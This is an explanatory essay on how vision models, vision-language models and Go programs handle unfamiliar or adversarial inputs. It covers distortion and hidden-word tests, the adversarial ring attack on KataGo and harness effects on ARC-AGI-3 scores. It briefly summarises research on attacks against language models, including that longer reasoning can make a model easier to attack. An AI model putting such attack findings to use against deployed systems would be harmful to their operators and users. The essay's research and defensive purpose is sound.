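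Researchers tested 58 vision models and 19 people on pictures with six kinds of distortion. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories. The best model roughly matched the best person on three distortions and clearly beat the best person on the other three. People still did better than every model on the strongest version of the vertical-line distortion.

This is the best evidence here that newer models can handle some kinds of unfamiliar input. It is consistent with the results on renditions, because the distorted pictures began as ImageNet photographs and many of the models had trained on ImageNet. The models' advantage was clearest when stickers or geometric shapes covered parts of the photograph, or when its brightness varied from square to square. All three distortions leave parts of the original surface visible, which helps a system that is good at using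 fragments.

The models also made different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measured error consistency, which is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 if their failures overlap only as much as expected by chance. It ranged from 0 to 0.4 between people and models. A model that is as accurate as people may therefore still fail where a person wouldn't expect it to.

### Unusual views, with people for comparison

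*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) provided the human baseline that earlier pose tests had lacked. The study used pictures of 3D models of 51 objects, upright and rotated, with two possible names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%.

| Observer | Rotated objects named correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.9 |
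| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7 |
| People, 0.15 seconds | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o | 84.8 |
| People, 0.04 seconds | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5 |

The five networks had averaged 99.6% on upright objects. The test was somewhat unfair to them, because Ollikka and colleagues chose almost half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them. On the rest, the five averaged 80%, still well below people. EfficientNet failed on only 14.5% of random rotations. Inception-v3 failed about 97% of the time in a 2018 test, but that test also varied the object's distance and position.

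People needed time to do well. With only 0.04 seconds, they were about as accurate as the networks, but they made different mistakes. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people got it right from the overall structure.

Ollikka and colleagues could not explain why Gemini did so well. It may have compared both names with the picture before answering, as a person can, or its training data may have contained more unusual views. All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them several times. The scores show that a vision-language model could match people on this test two years ago, but not how the models of 2026 compare with each other.

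Work on shape and texture has continued, mostly with smaller research models. Burgert and colleagues report that modern training methods and designs, including vision transformers, substantially reduce reliance on local shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that models rely more on shape when their training is modelled on how human vision develops. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds a similar shift when language guides an image network's training, in tests on a small version of ImageNet. The last two studies use images with conflicting shape and texture, so the objections to such tests also apply to them.

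### Small changes chosen by an attacker

Sketches and overturned buses are natural shifts, which differ from small adversarial perturbations, the faint static that makes a classifier mislabel an image. Attackers often use the network's own calculations to find the tiny pixel changes that most increase its error. Alcorn and colleagues point out that such a precise combination of unrelated pixel changes has almost no chance of occurring naturally. A good score on sketches or odd poses is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can resist these attacks.

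Adversarial training helps, but has not solved the problem. Bartoldson and others reported in 2024 that their best classifier was 74% accurate on CIFAR-10, a test with small photographs in ten categories, when attackers could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Later classifiers may have done better. Without an attack, the best classifiers get nearly all of these photographs right. The researchers estimated that people would get only about 90% of the attacked pictures right, because some of the changes make the original label wrong, so a perfect score would not be a sensible target.

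## Can vision systems see a picture made of separate elements?

A 7 drawn in Go stones consists of 17 identical discs, none of which suggests a digit on its own. It lacks the continuous outline that helps identify a sketched dog and the paint that helps identify a bus lying on its side. The 7 is a global form, a shape given by the arrangement of its elements. Coins or buttons in the same arrangement would also make a 7, but the same stones arranged differently would not.

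In 1977 the psychologist David Navon separated the two levels by showing people large letters made of small ones, such as this H made of S's:

```
S · · · S
S · · · S
S S S S S
S · · · S
S · · · S
```

The choice of small letters hardly mattered when people had to name the large letter, but a conflicting large letter slowed them down when they had to name the small ones. Navon concluded that people process the overall shape before the details. Later experiments found that the order can reverse if the large letter is very big or contains only a few small ones, but people can normally read both the large and the small letters.

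A system that relies on small patches would detect the S's but miss the H. It would also struggle with the 7, because a small patch from the stem contains two or three stones along a diagonal, which could equally belong to an X or a Z. To tell these shapes apart, the system has to relate stones at opposite ends of the figure.

### Same parts, different animal

Texture bias could hide a network's ability to use overall shape, so Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested networks in 2022 on black-and-white silhouettes, which have no texture. They cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. This kept most local details of the outline but disrupted their overall arrangement. They concluded that the networks, unlike people, did not take that arrangement into account. The method cannot test symmetrical shapes, because flipping half of one changes nothing.

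*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, by Fenil Doshi and colleagues at Harvard, uses pairs of pictures made from exactly the same parts. An image generator produces 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. At each step, the generator predicts how to improve both pictures and combines the two predictions, so the pieces gradually come to suit both animals.

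A model has to name both animals in a pair to get credit. With nine possible animals, random guesses would succeed on about one pair in 81. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models on 72 pairs, with results that included these:

| Model | Pairs with both animals named correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| SigLIP, a vision transformer trained on pictures with text | 77.8 |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on pictures without labels | 61.1 |
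| A vision transformer trained on labelled pictures | 23.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7 |
| BagNet-33 | 5.5 |

The best models scored nearly as well as people, who saw each picture for 0.75 seconds, followed by visual noise. Accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted anagram performance poorly. SigLIP and the transformer trained on labels both got about 75% of ImageNet photographs right, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams. Training on repainted pictures, which greatly increases shape bias, had little or no effect on anagram performance.

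The most successful models had learned either from pictures with text or from pictures without labels. Such models usually learn from far more than ImageNet's million or so photographs, so any difference between SigLIP and the label-trained transformer could come from the training method, the amount of data, or both.

The researchers also tested which patches of the picture DINOv2 relied on. Its score collapsed when they let each patch in the middle layers use information only from patches one or two steps away, but barely changed when they allowed information only from more distant patches. The transformer trained on labels depended less on distant patches.

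ResNet-50 and EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring model, showed a related difference. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, two pictures made of the same pieces produced similar activity. By its last layers, two pictures of wolves produced more similar activity than a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. In ResNet-50's last layer, activity was still more similar for pictures made of the same pieces than for pictures of the same animal.

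These results show that some vision models use the arrangement of parts. But the pieces of an anagram are not identical, and unlike a Go stone, a piece can contain something like an ear or a tusk that may help the model recognise the picture.

### Objects drawn in dots and dashes

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) used images that are a closer match to the stones. They were made from photographs of 48 everyday objects, such as cups, boots and sewing machines, with the outlines replaced by either separate dots or short dashes that followed the direction of the outline. The fullest version had as many of these elements as would fit without overlapping, and the sparsest had 12% of that number. To see the object, a viewer has to join the separate fragments into one outline, which is called contour integration.

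Fifty people took part. Half were shown pictures made of dots, and the other half pictures made of dashes. They saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose among 12 kinds of object, so random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. On average, they chose correctly 59% of the time across all conditions, including the original photographs and unbroken outlines, which they found easy.

The researchers tested 1,038 vision models. For 621 of them, they could translate the model's ordinary ImageNet labels into the 12 answers. They also gave every model a linear probe, trained on 120 new pictures at each level of fragmentation. The curves that they fitted to the results of people and existing models give approximately these scores:

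| | 12% of the elements | 35% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% |
| Models with a trained probe | 25% | 35% | 44% |
| Models using their ordinary labels | 7% | 11% | 15% |

The probes did at least as well as people when a picture had very few elements, but people gained much more from extra elements. The comparison gave the probes an advantage, because the people had practised only with other kinds of object. The clear exception was GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, whose results were almost indistinguishable from people's. It received the same instructions as the people and no extra training.

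The size of a model's training set was the best predictor of success, with a correlation of 0.814, compared with only 0.334 for the computation a model used per picture. By itself, training set size could account for about 66% of the variation in success (the square of its correlation), and computation per picture about 11%. The correlation with training set size may exaggerate the benefit of more data for this particular skill, because Lonnqvist and colleagues trained 514 of the models themselves, some on only about 500 pictures, and a model trained on so few would be bad at recognising almost anything.

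The type of network made little difference. Among models trained only on ImageNet, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and vision transformers 31.2%. Similarly, replacing convolution with a transformer didn't stop Go programs from misjudging rings.

People and models both did better with dashes than with dots, because a dash shows the outline's direction. Models that benefited more from dashes also tended to score higher overall and have larger training sets. The researchers conclude that networks can learn contour integration from enough data, without a special mechanism for it.

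Go stones are dots, so they belong to the harder condition, but a 7 is a much simpler shape than a sewing machine.

When the researchers trained small networks on ImageNet together with fragmented versions of its pictures, the networks got better at recognising the fragmented pictures but slightly worse at recognising ordinary photographs.

An earlier experiment tested whether networks can tell if a line closes up, which also matters for recognising rings of stones. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) explains that people easily detect closed outlines, even among many open ones. The researchers expected this to be difficult for networks because they believed that networks use mainly local information. According to Lonnqvist and colleagues, a retrained ResNet-50 did well on pictures like those it had been trained on but generalised very badly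 to others. A network can therefore separate closed lines from open ones in one set of pictures without learning a rule that works for all pictures.

### Words hidden in scenery

GPT-4o's test used only dots and dashes on a plain background. Vision-language models have done much worse when the elements are themselves pictures.

In *Position*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 15 such models a set of tasks called the Turing Eye Test. In 150 of its pictures, pieces of scenery form the strokes of a word, which becomes readable when the picture is small or far away. Another 150 imitate colour-vision test plates, in which dots of one colour form a character among dots of other colours.

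Every model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o1, scored zero on both tasks at the first attempt. With 32 attempts at each picture, the best model found one of the 150 hidden words, and another correctly read two of the 150 dot plates. In one example, Gemini correctly described a castle on a cliff, found no writing, and answered that the hidden word must be "castle".

The researchers then retrained different parts of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Retraining only the vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers for the language model, raised the first-attempt score on hidden words from zero to 86.7%, and the score on the dot plates reached 87.3%. Retraining only the language part left the scores at zero on hidden words and 0.7% on the dot plates. The improvement from retraining the vision encoder didn't carry over to pictures in other styles.

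Gao and colleagues argue that these models lose the necessary detail before they start to reason about the picture, so further reasoning can't recover it. The retraining results support this for the original models. The researchers also conclude that better training is not enough and that models need a new design in which reasoning can guide vision. This conclusion is less certain, because the existing design learned the task well once it had examples, and its failure on other styles could mean that the examples were too alike.

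### Why does shrinking the picture help?

In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) found a much simpler remedy. They made 112 pictures of ordinary scenes, half with a hidden word and half with a hidden object such as a face or an animal. They adjusted the generator so that people could still make out the hidden content. When asked directly, eleven vision-language models identified only 0% to 5.4% of it. Telling a model to zoom out or adjust the contrast made almost no difference, and even naming the hidden word in the question rarely helped.

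The researchers then shrank each picture from 512–1,440 pixels to 32–128 pixels. The models now identified 91% to 100% of the hidden words and objects. Changing the brightness and contrast of the full-size picture to imitate squinting almost always failed.

One reason that shrinking works is that it averages neighbouring pixels. Suppose the hidden letter makes part of a scene 10 brightness levels lighter, while leaves, windows and shadows vary by about 40 levels from pixel to pixel. Reducing the width from 1,024 pixels to 64 turns each block of 16 by 16 pixels into one. If the variations were independent, averaging k × k pixels would divide them by k:

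40 / 16 = 2.5 levels

The letter would still be 10 levels lighter than its surroundings, so that difference would go from a quarter of the variation to four times the variation. In a real picture, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the gain is smaller, but shrinking still removes details much smaller than the letter's strokes and keeps the strokes.

Shrinking a picture can also reduce the number of patches a model has to combine. Many vision transformers use patches about 14 pixels wide, so a picture 1,024 pixels wide has about 73 patches per row, while one 64 pixels wide has four or five. Li and colleagues found that the full-size pictures produced about 1,000 nearly identical pieces of visual information, compared with about ten after shrinking. In the full-size pictures, the models' attention went mainly to background details.

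It is unclear whether shrinking a picture helps more by removing detail or by reducing the number of patches. LLaVA-1.5, one of the 11 models, rescales every picture to the same size before processing it, so shrinking removes detail without changing the number of patches. It still found 91% of the words, which suggests that removing detail can be enough. Gao and colleagues also found that shrinking helped, but they report that accuracy fell when they shrank a picture and then enlarged it again, which also removes detail. Their result is hard to interpret because the standard models already scored zero on the full-size pictures, so their accuracy could not fall any further.

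### How large should a picture of a Go board be?

A Go network's 19-by-19 input has no fine detail, such as leaves or windows, for averaging to remove. The network's failure to report the digit therefore can't have the same cause as a vision-language model's failure to read a word hidden in a picture of a city street.

A vision-language model usually receives a photograph or screenshot of the board. If the board is 1,000 pixels wide, each point gets about 53 pixels, and the area containing the 7 covers more than 1,000 patches. If the image is shrunk to five pixels per point, the board is 95 pixels wide and the same area covers about ten patches, which is within the range where every model in *SemVink* did well.

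Shrinking the board to one pixel per point would probably make it too small. Li and colleagues tested five models on one picture, with the words "New York" hidden in it, at several sizes. All five succeeded between 32 and 128 pixels, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-VL failed between 8 and 32, the range that includes a 19-pixel board. Five models and one picture can't establish an exact limit, but the result is a reason to enlarge the raw array of stones before showing it to a model.

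Recognising a bare 7 may not require any of this. Black stones contrast strongly with an empty wooden board, and the wood grain and grid lines obscure them far less than a detailed street scene obscures a hidden word. In this respect the board is closer to the fragments that GPT-4o recognised.

The task becomes harder if other stones surround the digit. If white stones fill most of the points around a black 7, the board resembles a colour-vision plate with fewer dots and much stronger contrast. Extra black stones would make the digit even harder to recognise. Shrinking the image removes details smaller than a stone, but a stray black stone is as large as the stones that form the digit and would blur into them.

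### Counting the lines on an altered board

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on Go boards with one line added or removed. The stones on these boards did not form pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini were asked to count the horizontal or vertical lines, and all five scored 0%. Across altered boards from four games, including Go, chess and Sudoku, they averaged 2.3%.

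The Go boards were part of a larger test with animals, logos, flags and other familiar things. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but averaged 17% on the altered ones. In 75.7% of cases they gave the answer that was right for the usual version, such as four legs for a five-legged dog.

A model that recognises a Go board can answer "19" from memory, so a correct answer on an ordinary board doesn't show that it can count lines. If it fails on a board with 18 or 20 lines, it may not have counted the lines at all, or it may have counted them badly.

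Other results suggest that memory plays a large part. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the familiar background, average accuracy over the whole test rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Writing the subject's name on the altered picture, such as "Adidas" beside a logo with four stripes, lowered accuracy by two to six points. In the animal pictures, a linear probe could read the number of legs from the output of vision encoders with 95% accuracy, but the models' answers didn't reflect this information.

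Weak counting also contributes to the errors, since accuracy was still only 38% without the familiar background. In altered flags, the models did worse on stripes than on stars, perhaps because stripes lie right next to each other. The lines on a Go board are also close together. Two models with special training in counting averaged 36% on the altered pictures. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the questions were hard for them too.

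The models also followed patterns they could not have memorised. The researchers invented grids in which the number of marks per cell changed in a regular way, then broke the pattern in one cell. When asked about that cell, the models gave the correct answer 22% of the time and an answer that fitted the surrounding pattern 43% of the time.

Some models' scores rose to about 40% on part of the test as they reasoned for longer, then fell with further reasoning. When given tools for cropping and enlarging pictures, o4-mini used them on only about 30% of the questions and improved by only two points. GPT-5 and Grok 4, both released later in 2025, showed similar biases.

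A model shown a 7 made of Go stones might likewise answer that the picture shows a game of Go, which is true but omits the digit. Asking "Which digit do the stones form?" would make the digit harder to miss, but it would also reveal that there is one, so a correct answer would not show that the model would have noticed it unprompted.

### Can a current model name a picture made of stones?

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which a vision-language model had to name a picture made of Go stones. Nor does anyone seem to have published results from the Turing Eye Test, *SemVink* or the altered game boards for models released in 2026. Developers have since replaced the models that scored zero on hidden words and altered boards, so those scores are weak evidence of what the newest models can do.

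A current model would probably recognise a 7 or a heart easily if there were no other stones on the board. GPT-4o could already recognise more complicated objects drawn in dots, and a model with a tool for resizing pictures could shrink the picture of the board, though it might not try this unprompted. It is much harder to predict whether a model would recognise a digit hidden among the stones of an ordinary game.

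The answer may also depend on whether the model receives the board as an image or as text. A board typed out as 19 rows of symbols is a picture made of characters, but a language model reads the rows as one long sequence. With one symbol per point and a line break after each row, the point directly below another comes 20 symbols later. The stem of the 7 runs down and to the left, so each of its stones comes 19 symbols after the one above. To see the stroke, the model has to detect that regular spacing in the text, whereas in an image the stones are visibly close together.

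A fair trial would again need randomly scattered stones as a control, because a model that names a digit whenever someone asks for one could otherwise appear to succeed. It would also need an open question, such as "What do you notice about this board?", to test whether the model notices the picture without a hint, and a direct question about the digit to test whether it can name the picture at all.

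Even a perfect score would not show that the model had generalised to a new kind of picture. Pixel art, cross-stitch patterns, dot-matrix signs and hearts made of small objects are common online, and photographs of Go stones arranged in shapes are probably there too. CLIP did much better on drawings when its training data included other drawings, and the same could be true of pictures made of dots. To find out, developers would have to train the model again without pictures of this kind and then show it the board.

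## What do such tests show about robustness?

When a Go program fails on a strange board, people often conclude that it doesn't understand Go, or that it isn't robust. The conclusion about understanding depends on an argument like this:

1. The program fails on a strange board.
2. What it fails at is part of playing Go.
3. A player who understood Go would not fail in that way.
4. Therefore, the program does not understand Go.

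The conclusion about robustness also starts from premises 1 and 2, but continues differently:

5. Such boards occur in use, either by chance or because somebody wants the program to fail.
6. Therefore, the program is not robust.

### Did the program fail at Go?

Premise 1 assumes that the arrangement of the stones caused the failure, which may not be true. When Lan and colleagues misled KataGo by adding pointless stones, its errors came partly from the odd move history that those stones implied.

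Premise 2 is false if the program merely fails to name the picture. Nobody trained KataGo to name digits, so its failure to name the 7 is not evidence about how well it plays Go. The failure is not evidence about robustness either, because a system can only be robust or fragile at something it is meant to do.

A program that chooses a losing move on a strange board has failed at Go. If such boards come up only by chance, the harm depends on how often they occur. Failures that an opponent can cause at will matter most in use, because the rarity of these boards in ordinary games then gives no protection.

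It also matters whether people can describe the fault. The program trained against KataGo won with a plan that fits into a few sentences, and players could learn it from each other. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* points out that the program might instead have won through a series of slightly inferior moves in which no human could find a strategy.

### Would a player who understood Go have avoided it?

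Premise 3 fails for many strange boards, because people who understand a game also do worse when its patterns are unfamiliar. Chess masters remember positions better than weaker players do, but they lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. The premise does hold for large rings of stones, because someone who has played Go for a few months could often have saved the group that KataGo lost.

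The conclusion to draw from such tests depends on what "understand" means. Before the ring attack, the LessWrong writer had been certain that programs like AlphaGo had robustly learned what liberties and living groups are. The post left open whether KataGo almost has these concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could fix, or has so many errors that attackers would find a new one after every repair.

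Later evidence lies between the two but closer to the second, since the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested worked poorly against new kinds of ring. This supports a narrower conclusion than 4, namely that these programs lack a reliable general way to judge large rings. The evidence doesn't support the claim that they understand nothing about captures, since they judge captures well enough to beat professionals.

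### Can an attacker mislead people too?

In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Communications* that used images altered to mislead classifiers. They showed people two versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even though neither looked like one. One version contained faint changes that pushed a classifier towards "cat". People picked that version more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

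The experiment shows that human vision responds to some of the same faint signals as artificial networks. The changes only slightly biased people's forced choices, whereas such changes cause confident errors in classifiers. However, the researchers computed the changes using artificial networks. Nobody can run a copy of a person's visual system millions of times to find the changes that mislead it most, so the human worst case is unknown. Comparing a network under attack with a person who has not been attacked in the same way therefore favours the person.

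### How can a fault hardly affect a rating and still lose every game?

Average-case performance is how well a system does over the inputs it normally receives, with common inputs counting more than rare ones. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the most harmful input an attacker can produce.

Suppose a Go program has one fault that always loses the game. If a share q of its games reach the fault, and it wins a share p of the rest, its overall score is

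s = (1 − q) × p.

If p is 0.9 and q is one in 100,000 against an ordinary strong rival, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.899991. By the Elo formula, the program's lead falls from 381.70 to 381.68 rating points, a difference too small to show on any rating list.

If an opponent can force the fault in every game, q is 1 and the score is 0, however large p is. The opponent has changed only how often games reach the fault, not the program or the fault itself.

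Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a fault that appears in about one game in 100,000. A tester would need about 300,000 games to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the fault were equally common in training, a run of 4.2 million games, like the one Wu described for KataGo in 2019, would contain about 42 examples, and that may be far too few to correct it.

Large rings that aren't already safe may be more common than this. But even if they occurred in 0.1% of games, the upper limit of Wu's estimate, and the program lost every one of those games, its lead over the same rival would fall by less than two points.

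Even without an attacker, a fault can matter if enough people use the system. In a service that answers a million requests a day, a fault that affects one request in 100,000 would occur about ten times a day. This is a reliability problem, and a rough estimate of the fault's frequency is enough to plan for it. Such an estimate is of little use against an attacker, who can trigger the fault as often as their method allows.

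### Is KataGo still superhuman?

Commenters disputed the title of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. An earlier version described Go as "unsolved", and readers objected to that too, because a game is solved when its result under perfect play is known. No program has solved full-size Go in that sense.

One critic argued that people had only carried out a strategy that a computer found using a significant amount of computation. The post's author replied that a chess player who uses a computer to prepare a winning line against Magnus Carlsen, and then plays it, has beaten Carlsen. Players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and where they learned them doesn't change the result.

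The critic answered that it would be much less clear who had won if the player had first queried a perfect simulator of Carlsen millions of times. The author still saw a difference, because a human cannot memorise every possible continuation and so has to learn a general plan and apply it to new positions. The author also doubted that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit.

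The world's top-ranked player was then rated 3,828. A member of the team behind the attack calculated that someone who won 3.5% of games against that player would be rated about 3,245, among the top 250 in the world. The adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, but it lost to the team member, a weak amateur.

Most of this dispute is about what "superhuman" means. KataGo is superhuman in the sense that it gets better results than any person against opponents who try to play good Go, but not in the stronger sense that no person can reliably beat it. Cohen accepts that Go programs play far better than people but still regards the exploits as symptoms of a systemic limitation, and these two views are consistent. An argument that a system is safe to rely on because it is superhuman depends on the stronger sense, which does not apply to KataGo.

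### Are Go programs a fair guide to other systems?

Tseng and colleagues consider Go an unusually favourable setting for achieving robustness. Go programs outperform people by a much wider margin than most image classifiers or language models do, and an attacker can make only legal moves. Making an image classifier more robust can reduce its accuracy on ordinary pictures, but they see no such fundamental trade-off in Go, where the opponent is always trying to win. The defenders also had a specific attack to work on, simple enough to explain to a novice. They argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, nobody should assume that high average performance and simple defences will be enough elsewhere.

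Go also puts the defending program at a disadvantage in some respects. The attacker chooses half the moves in a game that may last hundreds of turns, and one mistake can decide it. KataGo has to answer every move, whereas other systems can refuse a request or pass it to a person. In the experiments, the attacker could train for months against a copy of the program that never changed. A company that offers a model over the internet can limit the number of queries, watch for repeated attempts and update the model. Systems that learn from more varied data than self-play may also have fewer gaps in what they have learned.

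KataGo shows that a system with excellent average performance can still have poor worst-case performance. This one example can't be used to estimate how often other systems would fail or how much effort it would take to attack them, so researchers have to measure both for each system. Tseng and colleagues also cite work in which image classifiers and language models fail badly on adversarial inputs, so concern about those systems doesn't depend on an analogy with Go.

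### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

In Go, extra search reduced the losses but did not end them. Howe and others reported in 2025 that larger language models were not consistently harder to attack unless they had special safety training. Larger models learned more from each example of an attack, but attackers succeeded more often when they used more computation.

In 2025, Zaremba and others at OpenAI found that many attacks, though not all, worked less often when a model spent more computation on its answer. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) warns that longer reasoning can make a model easier to attack if the attacker has access to the reasoning.

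### A benchmark made of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, tests how AI systems cope with unfamiliar patterns. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. The designers left out numbers, letters and recognisable pictures such as flowers so that players could not rely on cultural knowledge.

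The score depends on how many actions the AI needs. If a person in the human baseline completes a level in *h* actions and the AI completes it in *a* actions, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs more than about five times as many has to stop. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that completed only the first, in as many actions as the baseline, would score 1/15, or 6.7%.

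The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it made almost no progress. A higher score is harder to interpret because it depends on both how many levels a model completes and how many actions it takes. In July, Alberto interpreted GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten, but a model that completed every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would get the same score.

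Scores rose quickly, and they also depended on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what the model can remember between moves:

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's own | Private | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's own | Private | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's own | Private | 30.2% |
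| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | Probably public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Schema | Public | 99.0% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's own | Private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | One using OpenAI's context management | Private | 99.9% |

A failure alone gives little indication of how long it will last. Even on ARC Prize's own harness, scores rose enough within six months to show that the March failure was not a permanent limit. KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones lasted much longer, although its developers trained against it directly.

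### How much of the score belongs to the model?

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so a model that has worked out a hidden rule can keep using it without having to write it down or discover it again.

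The harness made more difference than how hard the model reasoned. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness with reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

Constantin's title overstates the harness's role. OpenAI had already used similar memory settings with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 38.3% according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Retained reasoning was therefore not enough by itself, and Astra must have used it better. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for these games. He rules out software that contains knowledge of the benchmark.

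OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol doesn't show that Sol beat Opus 5, because OpenAI probably used the public games, which are easier than the private ones. The Decoder compares the 38.3% with Sol's official 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%. But OpenAI reports a threefold rise in the title of *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%. It is about three times 13.3%, the score that *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives for Sol on the public games.

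Zeng and colleagues' 99% score also comes from the public games, and ARC Prize has not verified it. Their harness, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. When one model scored below 80 on a game, they ran the game again with a second model and kept the higher score. The result shows how much a good procedure can get out of existing models, but it is weak evidence of how well the procedure would work on new games, because a developer can study the public ones in advance.

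A trial reported in *ARC-AGI-3* shows the danger of judging robustness from a single game. Researchers built a harness after studying three public games. On one version of a game they had not studied, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it.

### Were the games still unfamiliar?

A test that is out-of-distribution for one model can be familiar to another. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a sign of this in older versions of the benchmark, where each puzzle is a grid of coloured squares given to the model as numbers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Those are the right colours, but the prompt had not mentioned them. The ARC Prize Foundation concludes that puzzles of this kind were well represented in the model's training data.

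Even if a test's puzzles are secret, a developer can train for it by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, checking the solutions automatically and using the correct ones as training data. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 therefore use mostly different mechanics from the public games.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning considers these results consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, though they can't show what data Anthropic used. OpenAI released Astra after ARC-AGI-3's format was public, so its score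 there may also reflect such training.

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores are averages over games that the designers chose in advance, so they don't measure worst-case performance. No opponent searched for games that Astra in particular would lose. KataGo would also have done extremely well on a random sample of Go games.

### What a sound test must specify

The description of the task has to include everything that could change the result. For a Go board, this includes what the system is asked to do (name the picture, choose a move or report that the position is odd), the number of search visits and the move history. For a language model, it also includes the harness, the reasoning effort and whether the board is given as an image or as text.

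A report of a human baseline has to state who took part and what they did. The claim that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, and a typical person might fail many of the games. The standard for efficiency can also change. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the March version used the second-best of ten players. By April, the baseline was a player nearer the middle of those who completed each level. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and ranked third in the March figures, and scored 0.50% and ranked first in the April figures.

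Testers can check for training overlap by looking for close matches in the training data or, better, by retraining the system without them. If the developer keeps the data secret, testers can compare the system's score with its score on a second set of new problems that the developer has never had access to, as Ning did. A large gap between the two scores would be a reason to doubt the higher one, though it wouldn't prove overlap, because one set may be harder.

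A claim of robustness also has to state the attacker's access and budget. Results depend heavily on whether the attacker can query a copy of the system, inspect its weights or read its reasoning, and on whether the system can change during the attack. The budget should cover queries, computation and failed attempts. For example, a tester who stopped training the original ring adversary early would have wrongly reported that KataGo was safe.
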